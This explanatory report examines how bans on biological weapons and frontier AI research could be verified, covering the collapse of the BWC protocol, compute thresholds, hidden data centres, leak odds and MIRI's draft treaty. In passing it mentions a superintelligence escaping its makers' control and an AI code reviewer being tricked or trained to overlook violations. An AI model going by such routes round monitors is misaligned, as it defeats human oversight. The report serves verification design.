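The draft would have made inspections easier to block than they are under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A challenge inspection under that convention goes ahead unless its council votes to stop it, while an investigation of a suspected biological weapons laboratory would have needed a vote in favour.

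More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part wanted to base a final deal on the draft protocol (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*). On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept it, even with changes. Rissanen (2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*) called this a double rejection because Washington rejected both the draft and further talks on any such agreement. The session ended in August without even an agreed report (Rissanen, *A Turning Point to Nowhere*).

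### The American objections and the replies

In a speech reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001), Mahley argued mainly that inspectors would find nothing. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Chemical inspectors could start from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be converted to weapons work. States would therefore declare a nearly random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

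For example, if a hypothetical country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 and received five visits a year, inspectors would reach a given declared site about once a century and an undeclared one never. Mahley added that his government had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not give useful or complete information. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, he was saying that no amount of access would meet the transparency requirement.

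Supporters replied that he was judging the visits by the wrong standard, because the investigations were the tool for suspected cheats. Klotz (2019) argues that a random visit implies no accusation, so a state can receive one without embarrassment, and that regular visits would make false allegations easier to answer. Declarations would also have forced a cheating government either to list a large site and explain it to visitors, or to leave it out and risk a defector or a satellite exposing the omission.

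The Soviet case offers evidence both for and against a verification protocol. Several Biopreparat institutes were large enough, and handled dangerous enough germs, to fall under the declaration rules, and the 1991 visitors became suspicious within days. A protocol in force in the 1970s might have given Western governments reason to ask questions much earlier. But it would have done little against a team working in a few rooms of an undeclared building. It would also have depended on Soviet consent to visits, during which the host would have controlled access.

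Mahley's next objection concerned biodefence. The United States described the largest programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose. An enemy could learn from a list of projects which germs American troops had no protection against. But if negotiators narrowed the declarations to protect such secrets, a country that was cheating could leave out its weapons work too. He thought no wording could solve both problems.

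Six weeks later The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. The factory made only harmless bacteria, and American officials described all three projects as defensive, but they would have been alarmed to find a rival doing any of them. The Nevada project also supported Mahley's point about detection, since its purpose was to find out how easily someone could build such a plant unnoticed.

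Critics concluded instead from the episode that when a government keeps borderline projects secret, other countries have reason to suspect it and to start similar projects. Disclosing a programme's purpose, but not the details of its results, might have reassured them with only modest drawbacks. This argument is persuasive for vaccine research, but less so for work whose existence alone reveals a weakness.

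Mahley also worried about company secrets. Rivals might learn from the layout of a production line, or from the size of a tank, which reveals how much a firm expects to sell. A firm that covered its equipment might look guilty, and a hostile country or competitor could use this to spread false accusations. The trial visits are the best reply, because the teams could do their work while the hosts protected such information, though the reports cannot show what a skilled spy on the team would have noticed. Industry scientists brought together in 2001 by Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took a middle position. They thought inspections could work but that the draft's short visits by small teams were too weak.

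Some objections had nothing to do with inspection. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to end richer states' export controls on biological equipment. Mahley refused, saying the convention was a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty. In War on the Rocks, Daley counts both ordinary political disputes and the nature of the technology among the causes of the protocol's failure.

Mahley had voiced doubts before the Bush administration took office. In *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley* (Mahley, 1994), he told the convention's members that checks must suit the unique features of each weapon. But American diplomats had also helped weaken the draft that he later rejected as too weak, and by his own account it included several of their demands. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told Congress in July 2001 that even an imperfect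 protocol would make the country safer. His view appears with Mahley's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001).

### An AI system that everyone can trust

The convention still gives states some ways to handle suspicion. They can consult each other, complain to the UN Security Council and exchange annual reports on their laboratories, and some invite foreign experts to visit. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sorts these tools into legal, political and voluntary layers and calls verification the missing fourth layer. Russia used the complaint procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Security Council rejected its request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The accusation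 remained unresolved because nobody had inspected the laboratories.

In December 2022 the members broke a 21-year deadlock by setting up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification on its agenda. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision. In October 2025 its chair proposed that members create another body to design verification measures, including compulsory declarations and inspections on and off site. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) also encourages governments to hold new trial inspections with industry.

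On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump surprised diplomats at the UN General Assembly when he promised an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed verification for 24 years. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged the convention's members to use the political opening and worry less about the details.

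The United States gave few details. In October an American diplomat's speech, published as United States (2025), widened the idea to a "suite" of tools for enforcement, verification and implementation. Officials from four departments presented it in Geneva on 15 December. Jean Pascal Zanders, who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, described the event in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper, and its officials avoided a question about how anyone would confirm that such a system worked.

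AI could do the tasks on DiNanno's list, and some of them would be useful, but it needs data to analyse. Publications, shipping records and DNA orders come mostly from people who are not hiding their work, and a secret laboratory can stay out of all three. Information about that laboratory would have to come from the declarations, samples and visits that governments have failed to agree on since 1994.

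American diplomats have since focused on limiting what a future system could cover. In February 2026 they proposed verifying only the convention's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require their destruction, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Others wanted to include the article on peaceful cooperation, so that inspectors could also check whether rich countries were sharing technology. By August the Americans were questioning the phrase "legally-binding". India wanted any system to treat all members equally, while Iran and Russia had objected to the draft's general direction in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a further dispute, over whether exporting countries may refuse to sell biological materials and equipment.

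The August session still made progress. Delegates accepted a Dutch compromise on what the new verification body would discuss: forbidden activities, germs and their quantities, and equipment for delivering them, according to a United Nations transcript. By the end, they had agreed at least informally to 93.5 per cent of the report's text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) quotes the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warning that without a final agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

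Success there would not create any inspectors. The 2027 review conference would have to approve the new body. Under the October 2025 draft, that body would report to the following conference, expected in 2032. Dando and Whitby (2025) think the ban is unlikely to be strengthened quickly, but they expect that any effective system will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

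### What carries over to nanotechnology and AI

Early research on molecular nanotechnology could pass for ordinary chemistry, so checking it would raise most of the problems that defeated the protocol. Inspectors might have even less evidence to work with. A germ can be identified by its genome, and growing it in quantity requires nutrients that usually have to be bought, which helped expose Iraq's biological weapons program. Nobody knows what purchases or residues would reveal an early attempt to build an assembler.

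AI research differs from biological research more than nanotechnology does. A large training run is far more conspicuous than a germ laboratory, but software leaves no residue for inspectors to test. A team that expects an inspection can copy its code elsewhere and delete the original, whereas a germ laboratory has to be scrubbed and may still fail a swab test. Biopreparat showed that a government can hide the purpose of a large, visible institution, and that lesson applies to both AI and nanotechnology.

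Under a total research ban, inspectors would not have to judge whether an experiment was for defence or attack. But the ban would also end defensive work, including research on how to stop a runaway replicator or control a very capable AI system. Governments would press for exceptions, as they did for biodefence, and anyone breaking the ban could then claim their work fell under one.

The convention's record is also weak evidence of how an unverified ban would fare when the temptation to cheat is strong. Most countries have not made germ weapons for half a century, even without inspectors. But Lewis points out that such weapons are easy to make and hard to use, and may infect the attacker's own side. If governments expect molecular nanotechnology or superintelligence to let one country dominate the rest, they will have more reason to cheat than the Soviet Union had. They would have less reason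 if they came to believe that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, because it could then harm the country that built it, much as a germ can infect the attacker. Lewis thinks agreements start from a shared view of the danger, and he sees China and Russia as unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously with the United States.

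## How hard is forbidden AI research to detect?

An AI project needs specialised chips, electricity, skilled people, data and usually an existing model to build on. Outsiders can see most of these when a large company uses them, but a small team can use all five without attracting attention.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes three kinds of possible violator: a state with a secret project, perhaps in hidden data centres; a known and mostly law-abiding company such as OpenAI; and a rogue academic or small group acting out of conviction. Inspectors know where the company works and have to find out what its staff are doing there. In the other two cases, they first have to learn that the project exists.

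### What the research needs

| Input | What outsiders might see | Why they might miss a project |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Orders from a handful of manufacturers, shipments, large buildings | A few dozen fit in one room, and many owners use them lawfully |
| Electricity | Grid connections, substations, cooling equipment, waste heat | A small cluster uses no more power than an ordinary business |
| Skilled people | Hiring, relocations, scientists who stop publishing | Lawful AI work needs the same skills |
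| Data | Mass copying of websites, purchases of specialist material | A very large collection of text fits on a few hard drives |
| Existing models | Unusually heavy use of a company's online service | Anyone can download an open model and work offline |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers use compute to train large models and researchers use it to test ideas for better ones. But possessing chips is weak evidence of forbidden research. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread among many other users, any of whom could provide cover for a forbidden project.

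Skilled people are scarcer. Scher cites estimates of how many researchers matter to frontier AI, ranging from thousands (only technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer), and considers tens of thousands reasonable. An intelligence agency could watch a group of that size, though many of the researchers would still have lawful jobs in AI.

Nobody outside a company can see a finished model until the company releases it or talks about it. In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, voluntarily published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was markedly more capable than anything the company had on sale, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

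### Half the ideas needed eight chips or fewer

Researchers usually test an idea by training models with and without it and comparing the results. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute such tests took for 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

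In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Their experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine, which had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, it could repeat all the experiments in a little over a day.

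Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. One team used hardware equal to about 50 H100s to test a method for splitting training across many machines.

Limiting every researcher to eight H100 chips would have blocked only about half of the innovations Barnett studied, and so would capping total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of algorithms. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and he knows of no reliable way to find all such clusters worldwide. A server with eight of these chips draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric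 car.

Barnett's figures probably understate the compute researchers used, since published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. He also had no data on secret methods at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so a team working under a ban might manage with less.

The amount of computation and hardware required is also rising. Excluding innovations that took almost no operations, the total number of operations in each set of experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and hardware speed roughly doubled each year. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A thousand chips are harder to hide than eight, though they would still fit in a small data centre.

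Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The study supports the institute's view that a halt must restrict research as well as chips, but also suggests that the limits on research would be very hard to verify.

### Gains that appear only at scale

A small experiment may not show whether an idea matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, the researchers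 could explain a gain of less than 100 times at this scale.

The team then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The team calculated that it would have needed about 350 times as much at the scale of 2023 models. A new rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data also became more valuable as models grew. Together, the Transformer and this rule accounted for most of the progress the team could explain.

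The need to test ideas in large models makes a covert project easier to catch. A hidden team with eight chips might find a promising idea but couldn't tell whether it would work in a very large model without a bigger cluster, which is easier to see. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better, so a small team would discard them.

The figure of 350 is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Much of the recent progress has come from that stage.

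Both studies include the Transformer, and its history shows how their results are compatible. It accounts for the largest share of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured, yet its inventors tested it on one machine. Its advantage was visible in small models and grew with scale. A covert team could therefore make a major discovery on hardware that no inspector would find, and would need a larger cluster only to exploit it.

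### Why a limit on compute leaks

Since large clusters are the most visible part of AI development, many proposals would limit the number of operations used to train a model. Such a limit weakens as algorithms improve. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. If a research ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, reaching 10²⁵ would take nearly six years. Advocates want to ban research largely to gain this time.

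Thresholds based on training compute may already miss many advanced models. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were ahead of every rival. Regulators had often used 10²⁶ as the threshold for the most advanced models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a rule based only on that number could miss capable systems, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expected to bring more of the company's own models under regulation.

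Within hours of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute (backslashN, 2026). These agreements depend on any dangerous cluster being large enough to monitor. Another user replied that the claim was only about "most" models, so the very strongest ones could have used more compute.

The disclosure describes single training runs and leaves out the experiments that taught Anthropic how to train so efficiently. To build the same models with the same number of chips, a covert team would have to repeat those experiments, steal the results or hire people who know them. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

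Other measures can also miss capable models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. An inspector would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so this method can't detect a model that has been kept secret.

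### Could a data centre stay hidden?

The following figures illustrate how large a hidden data centre would have to be if its H100s ran at 40 per cent of their top speed and each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in three months | Chips needed to finish in a year | Power for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
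| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |

The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and independent researchers already track them using satellite images and building permits. An 11-megawatt site is an ordinary commercial data centre, and a 1-megawatt cluster could fit inside a factory or a university. A violator can therefore make a project much less visible by using a smaller site and accepting a slower run. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the site can be smaller still.

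Inspectors could instead try to account for every chip, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, but small errors would matter. If a country owned a million H100s and its records omitted 1 per cent of them, those 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and researchers need relatively few chips. When Anthropic argued for an internationally coordinated slowdown, it acknowledged that developers could hide AI training more easily than governments can hide nuclear facilities, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*.

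No treaty bans AI data centres, so governments have no record of finding illegal ones, and any estimate of the odds of detection must rest on judgement or on comparison with other secret sites. Secret nuclear sites have taken years to discover. Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2000, and an exile group exposed it in August 2002. Syria began building a reactor in about 2001, and foreign intelligence agencies did not identify it until shortly before Israel bombed it in September 2007. Both projects needed equipment that few lawful buyers want, whereas an illegal data centre would use the same chips, cables and cooling units as a legal one. Both sites were eventually discovered, so they may make detection look quicker than it usually is.

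The speed of discovery matters as much as its likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign intelligence agencies have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden data centre. Their chance of finding it would be 66 per cent within three years and 83 per cent within five. Those odds might deter a government whose project needed five years, but they would be much less of a deterrent to one that could finish in a year.

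### How many people can keep a secret?

The people involved may give a project away even if its buildings do not. Suppose that each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the project in any year, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people exposes it within *t* years is then:

1 − 0.999^(*n* × *t*)

| People who know | Chance of exposure within three years |
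|---|---|
| 5,000 | More than 99.99% |
| 500 | 78% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 10 | 3% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true yearly chance, which would vary with the country, the penalty for talking and the reward for it. The table shows how strongly secrecy depends on the size of the group. A project as large as a leading AI company would almost certainly leak, but a small one probably would not.

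The assumption that people decide independently whether to leak is doubtful. People on the same project share an employer, a security service and often a set of beliefs. A government can choose recruits for their loyalty, watch their families and tell most of the staff a cover story. Biopreparat had a huge workforce but hid its purpose for about sixteen years. A political crisis or one successful defection may also persuade several people to talk at around the same time.

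Shared conditions like these mainly affect large projects. Suppose there is an even chance that security is tight enough that nobody ever talks, and that otherwise each insider has a 0.2 per cent chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of exposing a project with 5,000 people drops from near certainty to about 50 per cent, while the chance for a project with 10 people stays at about 3 per cent. Inspectors should therefore not rely on a large project to leak, and a small one is unlikely to leak.

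A leaker also has to be believed. A former employee may have no documents, and a government that hears the story may doubt it or prefer to keep quiet. A ban would also leave fewer people doing forbidden research, but those who remained would be more committed and more careful. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

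### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work that used to require large teams. If ten people could direct thousands of AI agents, a project with the output of a large company would have the leak risk in the bottom row of the table. Scher points out that AI systems are very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. He adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer moral and legal objections than intensive monitoring of people, but inspectors can monitor only the systems they know about.

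Evidence from 2026 shows that this change is well under way but incomplete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes a test of AI systems' ability to reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had largely mastered the test fifteen months later. The article also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that one Claude model could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

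Faster work on individual tasks speeds up the whole field by a smaller amount. Earlier in the year, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had made engineering in AI companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is just one part of the work, and researchers still have to wait for experiments that need compute.

By November the estimates were higher. After examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development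 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI attributes its rapid gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But Pachocki expects that AI-driven research could produce a great many fundamental advances as soon as 2027.

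METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how hard it is to judge research from outside. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even before the cuts, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was invited and Anthropic cooperated, so inspectors facing a hostile company would learn less.

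Automated research still needs chips, both to run thousands of AI agents and to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI system's abilities only if its developers have enough compute to exploit them. Under that assumption, a sudden leap in algorithms would achieve little until the developers built or bought more chips. If the real world resembles that model, automation will make covert projects harder to find through their staff but not much harder to find through their hardware. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how severe the shortage of compute would be.

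### McGinnis's objection

The law professor John McGinnis argued in his 2010 essay *Accelerating AI* that governments could not verify a ban on AI and would do better to support research into making it safe. He had good reason to think so at the time. Two years later, a team in Toronto won an image-recognition contest and started the boom in neural networks. It had trained its system on two graphics cards made for video games, so no inspector could have found the project by looking for its hardware.

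AI has since become far more dependent on large installations, which McGinnis did not anticipate. A government can now detect many of the sites where companies train their biggest models, and it could probably verify a ban on the very largest runs. His claim still holds for small experiments. Even Scher, who wants to restrict such research, accepts that nobody could reliably find every cluster capable of it.

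A ban could still be useful even if it missed some of these experiments. Scher expects academics and small groups to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find an entirely new approach. An agreement that stopped the large companies and made secret work slow and risky might therefore delay superintelligence for years. A government that feared a rival's secret programme would need much more reliable detection, because one undetected success could put it at the rival's mercy.

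The dispute therefore depends largely on how much compute someone would need to build a superintelligence with the best algorithms they could find, which nobody knows. If it takes tens of thousands of H100s running for months, inspectors can look for a large installation. If a few hundred are enough, a state could hide the whole project in an ordinary building, and McGinnis's objection would apply to the finished system as well as the research.

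## What inspection system has been designed for a ban on AI research?

No government has set up a body to inspect AI research, but researchers have designed one in some detail. The fullest design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. This draft treaty of fifteen articles would halt work towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The drafters did not expect governments to adopt it soon, but wanted a text ready in case opinion changed.

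The draft restricts both chips and research because better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing power alone, and under a ban on research alone, companies could still build larger models with existing methods.

### A council of two

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Both countries would have to agree before the council acted. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, approve training runs and decide which research to forbid, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

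| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a model with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developer submits code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve; only listed methods allowed |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
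| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place or network | Owner registers them and keeps them in a monitored building |

The upper limit on training computation is low enough to prohibit another run the size of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

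Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The drafters estimate that 16 chips would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on unmonitored chips would be impractical. However, a researcher could legally own eight unmonitored chips, which were enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

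### Counting and watching the chips

Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. Owners could keep using their chips for permitted work, remotely if officials had moved them. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips themselves, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors.

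The drafters' appendix suggests that 120 days is too short. They expect officials to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days, but they allow two years for the rest. Satellite images become unreliable at about 1,000 chips. To find smaller clusters, officials would need sales records, informants and knowledge of the black market. Smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China through that market.

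Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, station staff in the building, or repeat some of the declared work to check the result. The technical body could also require slow connections between chips. Training a large model takes far more communication between chips than running a finished one, so a cluster with slow connections could run models but not train them efficiently. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

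The drafters worried less about people using existing models, because in August 2025 they saw no clear sign that those models could do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this judgement is already out of date. From the first day of a ban, inspectors would now have to check how people use existing models.

### Monitored research and banned research

The draft restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, advances in chip manufacturing, and more efficient chip designs. Some of this work would make AI more capable, and some would make violations harder to detect. The technical body would classify projects in these fields as "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, or "prohibited" research, which governments would have to stop. Work on a particular application, such as drug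 discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

The technical body could redraw the line between controlled and prohibited research as the field changed. This would keep the rules up to date, but scientists would have little warning of what was about to become illegal.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work or now work in neighbouring fields. An interviewee's own government could oversee the interview. Officials could also track where these people work and place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for tracking jobs. It has helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work since 1994.

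The draft agreement also adapts the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, compared with about five days under the chemical treaty. Officials could also search people leaving the site, which chemical inspectors may not do. But AI inspections would be much easier to block, because every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to one, whereas a chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory, and a veto would not prove guilt.

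Inspectors are supposed to pass on only what bears on the agreement, but the technical body would have to give the American and Chinese governments everything it received, to help their own intelligence services verify compliance. This would help two governments that do not trust an international body to judge for them. It would also revive the problem that damaged UNSCOM in Iraq, because it abandons Hans Blix's rule of giving intelligence agencies nothing in return for the information they supply.

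### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher, one of the four drafters, examined the research restrictions more closely in June 2026. He listed 28 mechanisms and ranked them by informal judgement because there were no trials to compare.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, review of research plans |
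| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs and training data, checks on what people ask existing models to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Not building AI that can do AI research, protecting models and algorithms from theft |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, national leaders could publicly order their officials to obey the ban, even if a superior told them otherwise.

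Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding covert projects. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel, and it would void any contract that forbids them to speak. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, but the agreement leaves out cash rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to defect.

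Insiders would also need a way to recognise a false declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting staff confidentially read some of what their employer has told inspectors. Inspectors would meet staff regularly in person, so that the employer could not easily silence them. A programme like this exposes few unrelated secrets, and governments could start one now. It would probably miss a small team that a government had chosen for loyalty.

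**Intelligence gathering.** Intelligence agencies could also start now, because they do not need the other side's permission. Arms treaties from the 1970s to New START endorse national technical means and forbid interference with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency searches scientific publications for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Agencies looking for AI projects could watch for hiring and chip rentals, especially by people already under suspicion, but they would find little evidence of a small cluster. The country being watched cannot control what else they learn. An agency that finds a violation may have to reveal its source to convince other governments.

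International search warrants could let inspectors search researchers' files for notes and records of experiments, which could prove what the researchers were working on. Scher cites ordinary criminal warrants and challenge inspections for chemical weapons as precedents. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. This would avoid the veto in the draft agreement if governments accepted the judge's decision. But inspectors need to know whom to search, and a team with any warning could delete its files. A search could also expose everything else on a researcher's computer. Governments would need a new treaty to create this power, and some constitutions might limit it.

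An AI system could read a declared company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only apparent violations to inspectors. If it worked as intended, inspectors would see very little of the code. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs, so companies could begin trials now. The review would catch forbidden experiments that pass through the company's systems, but not work on a private computer. Inspectors would still need proof that the review had covered everything, and that nobody had tricked the AI system or trained it to overlook violations.

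**Review of training runs.** A hidden team that discovers a better training method on a few chips will eventually want to use it on a large cluster. If inspectors monitor nearly all large clusters, they can require the code for each training run and look for unfamiliar methods. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they swab surfaces at declared sites for traces of undeclared work. Scher gives no precedent from AI or any other field. The review would miss a team with a large enough secret cluster. It would also expose a company's most valuable code unless software read it instead of people, and it cannot begin until governments have located the chips and started monitoring them.

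Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these tools for political repression or to suppress lawful research. The risk is high for software that records everything on a scientist's computer and low for a whistleblower hotline.

### Layers and weak links

Baker and colleagues designed a system for AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They divide the inspectors' job into four tasks:

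- confirming that declared work is what its owner says it is
- checking that this work obeys the rules
- making sure nobody uses declared chips for undeclared work
- finding undeclared clusters

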